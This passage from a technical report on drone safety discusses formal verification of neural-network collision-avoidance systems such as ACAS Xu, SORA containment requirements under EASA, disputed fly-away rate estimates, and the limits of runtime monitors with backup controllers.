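Julian (2019), in *Guaranteeing Safety for Neural Network-Based Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems*, calculated every way an encounter could develop if the aircraft's movements stayed within set bounds. With looser bounds, some encounters were potentially unsafe. Changing the controllers, for instance so that they alert more readily, could restore the safety guarantee.

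Bak and Tran (2022), in *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe*, tried to prove the prototype networks safe over their whole range of speeds. They made the task easy by assuming perfect sensors, instant obedience to each command and an intruder that flew straight. They worked backwards from every possible near-collision to check whether the networks' advice could have led to it, and the search usually found such a case in less than a minute. In one case, the drone was already moving clear of a faster aircraft coming from behind when the networks turned it back into that aircraft's path.

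The researchers did obtain a proof for a version that rounds its inputs, with drones flying at 1,000 to 1,200 feet per second. They found another near-collision at 964 feet per second. The industry standard for ACAS Xu covers speeds up to 600 knots, or about 1,013 feet per second, so the proof covers only about the top 1 per cent of that range.

Random simulation rarely finds such cases. When the two aircraft began at different heights and converged, 1.5 million simulated encounters produced an average of 0.07 near-collisions, or about one in 21 million. A system with such cases can also still have a good risk ratio, because it may prevent many collisions and cause only a few.

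Teuber, Mitsch and Platzer (2024), in *Provably Safe Neural Network Controllers via Differential Dynamic Logic*, removed the time limit that most closed-loop proofs have. They started from a set of climbs and descents that earlier research had proved safe indefinitely, then checked whether a network always chose from that set. Of eight networks for vertical avoidance, two were safe against an intruder in level flight and six were not. One of the six issued instructions to climb and then to descend, which led to a near-collision six seconds later. The two networks that were safe against a level intruder also failed in some cases when the intruder was climbing or descending.

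For each unsafe network, Teuber and colleagues listed every region of conditions in which it failed against an intruder in level flight. Each list contained between 5,259 and 49,428 regions. A monitor could use such a list to determine when to switch to a backup. Teuber and colleagues also point out that earlier research found the original ACAS X proposal unsafe. A network or safety net that copied the proposal's tables perfectly would also copy their errors.

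### Containment

SORA applies a similar idea to the whole drone. Its eighth step, *containment*, limits where the aircraft can go, whatever software is flying it. The drone should stay in its planned flight area and, if it leaves, come down within the safety margin around that area. The operator has already counted the people below the flight area and the margin. The *adjacent area* is beyond the margin, where the drone might crash after a *fly-away*.

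The adjacent area extends from the edge of the flight area as far as the drone could travel in three minutes at top speed, with a minimum of 5 kilometres and a maximum of 35. For the roof-inspection drone, which can fly at 35 metres per second, that is 6.3 kilometres. The operator uses the average population density there because a fly-away could go in any direction. The operator must also look for large outdoor crowds within 1 kilometre.

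| Requirement | Low | Medium | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Staying in the flight area | No single failure likely in one drone's lifetime takes it outside, or it leaves less than once in 1,000 hours | Same as low | The same must hold for single failures likely only a few times across a fleet, or it leaves less than once in 10,000 hours |
| Ending the flight | Immediately if the drone leaves | Same | Same |
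| Staying in the safety margin | No separate design rule | No single failure takes it outside, and software or electronics that could directly do so follow a recognised standard | Same as medium |
| Proof | Declaration, backed by a design review and tests of the means of ending the flight | Supporting evidence | EASA verifies the design |

EASA gives three ways to meet the medium-level rule on single failures: an independent flight termination system, a second independent control system that brings the drone down, or a tether. A termination system that gets its position data from the autopilot's receiver is not independent, because one false reading could send the drone off course and also keep the system from detecting the error.

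For a drone steered by a neural network, an independent termination system serves as both monitor and backup. The network's errors alone can no longer carry the drone beyond the margin, so it is mainly the termination system that must meet a recognised development standard. But containment does not protect people inside the flight area, and the safe action is usually to crash the drone deliberately. This is acceptable under SORA only because the rest of the assessment has already addressed the risk of a crash inside that area.

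The required level of containment rises with the number of people nearby and falls as the SAIL rises. If a stadium with 50,000 spectators is within 1 kilometre of the suburb, the roof-inspection drone needs medium containment at SAIL III but high containment at SAIL II, because SORA allows it to lose control ten times as often at SAIL II. An operator who fitted a high-robustness parachute to get from SAIL III to SAIL II would then need EASA to verify the containment as well.

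### How often do drones fly away?

For low containment, JARUS assumes that a drone leaves its flight area once per 1,000 hours and that attempts to end the flight then fail one time in ten. That gives one fly-away per 10,000 hours.

Franken, Metz and Zuidhof (2025) conclude in *Probability of a UAS Flyaway*, a paper for the Dutch association of professional drone operators, that both of JARUS's rates are about a hundred times too high. They base this on records from 37 of the association's members and four large foreign operators, who reported one fly-away in 1,411,183 flight hours, and on statements from the manufacturer DJI about six models, which on average left the flight area about 1.75 times per 100,000 hours.

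Their paper gives the operators' rate as 1.4 fly-aways per million hours, but one in 1,411,183 hours is about 0.7 per million. With only one event, the 95 per cent upper limit is about one in 300,000 hours, a rate still 30 times lower than JARUS assumes.

The data are weaker than this suggests. Operators supplied them voluntarily and benefit from a low figure. The association recorded how many flights its members made rather than how many hours they flew, and assumed that each flight lasted 20 minutes. Franken and colleagues acknowledge these objections but reply that no national authority has published better data. They propose compulsory reporting with common definitions, which would be the best way to settle the matter.

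Part of the disagreement comes from treating a limit as an estimate. EASA allows a rate of at most one in 1,000 for low containment, and a good drone may do far better. If DJI's figures are right, its drones already meet the numerical limit for high containment. Even with a low average rate, they would still need protection against single failures that could take them beyond the margin.

Franken and colleagues credit trained pilots with stopping many losses of control from becoming fly-aways. This is a reason not to apply the paper's fly-away rate to a drone that nobody can steer or to one with a new learned function.

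They also argue that a termination system makes a drone less safe, since the system is more likely to malfunction than the drone is to escape. They give no failure rates for termination systems, and the harm also depends on where the drone comes down. Suppose a system causes ten crashes for every fly-away it stops. If the flight area is farmland with one person per square kilometre and the surroundings are a town with 5,000, the fly-away would hit about 500 times as many people as the ten crashes combined. If the flight area is as crowded as its surroundings, the system does ten times as much harm as it prevents.

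### Functions that a monitor cannot protect

Runtime assurance needs a backup that is safe whenever the monitor switches to it, and some functions have none. Cutting the motors can be a safe backup for a small drone over farmland, but not for an air taxi carrying passengers. An aircraft landing in fog can safely climb away only if it has enough fuel or battery charge for another attempt. In collision avoidance, the right action depends on where the other aircraft is, and even taking no action can be fatal.

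If a manufacturer can build a conventional backup that does the whole job, the learned function is worth including only if it performs better in normal flight, for example by giving fewer unnecessary alerts, and if that benefit justifies the extra complexity.

False alarms reduce the benefit. Suppose the monitor checks the learned function ten times a second and wrongly rejects one safe output in 100,000. It would raise 0.36 false alarms an hour, or one about every 2 hours 47 minutes. The function in the earlier example is unsafe once in 1,000 hours, so the backup would take over unnecessarily 360 times for each time it was needed.

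Those takeovers can also be dangerous. If the backup fails once in 10,000 uses, false alarms alone would cause a failure about once in 28,000 hours, which is worse than the effect of the shared cause. Loosening the threshold would reduce the false alarms but let more unsafe outputs through.

The monitor also needs a definition of "unsafe" that it can check. A written rule is enough for speed, height or distance from a boundary. But for a network that detects other aircraft, the dangerous output is often "no aircraft", which is also the correct output for most of the flight. To identify the error, the monitor would have to detect the other aircraft itself.

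A monitor can partly check the camera's results. It can reject an aircraft that appears to jump a kilometre between two images, flag a picture unlike any in the training data, or compare the results with the positions that other aircraft transmit. But PilotEye is most useful for spotting a glider that transmits nothing, and then there is no transmitted position to compare.
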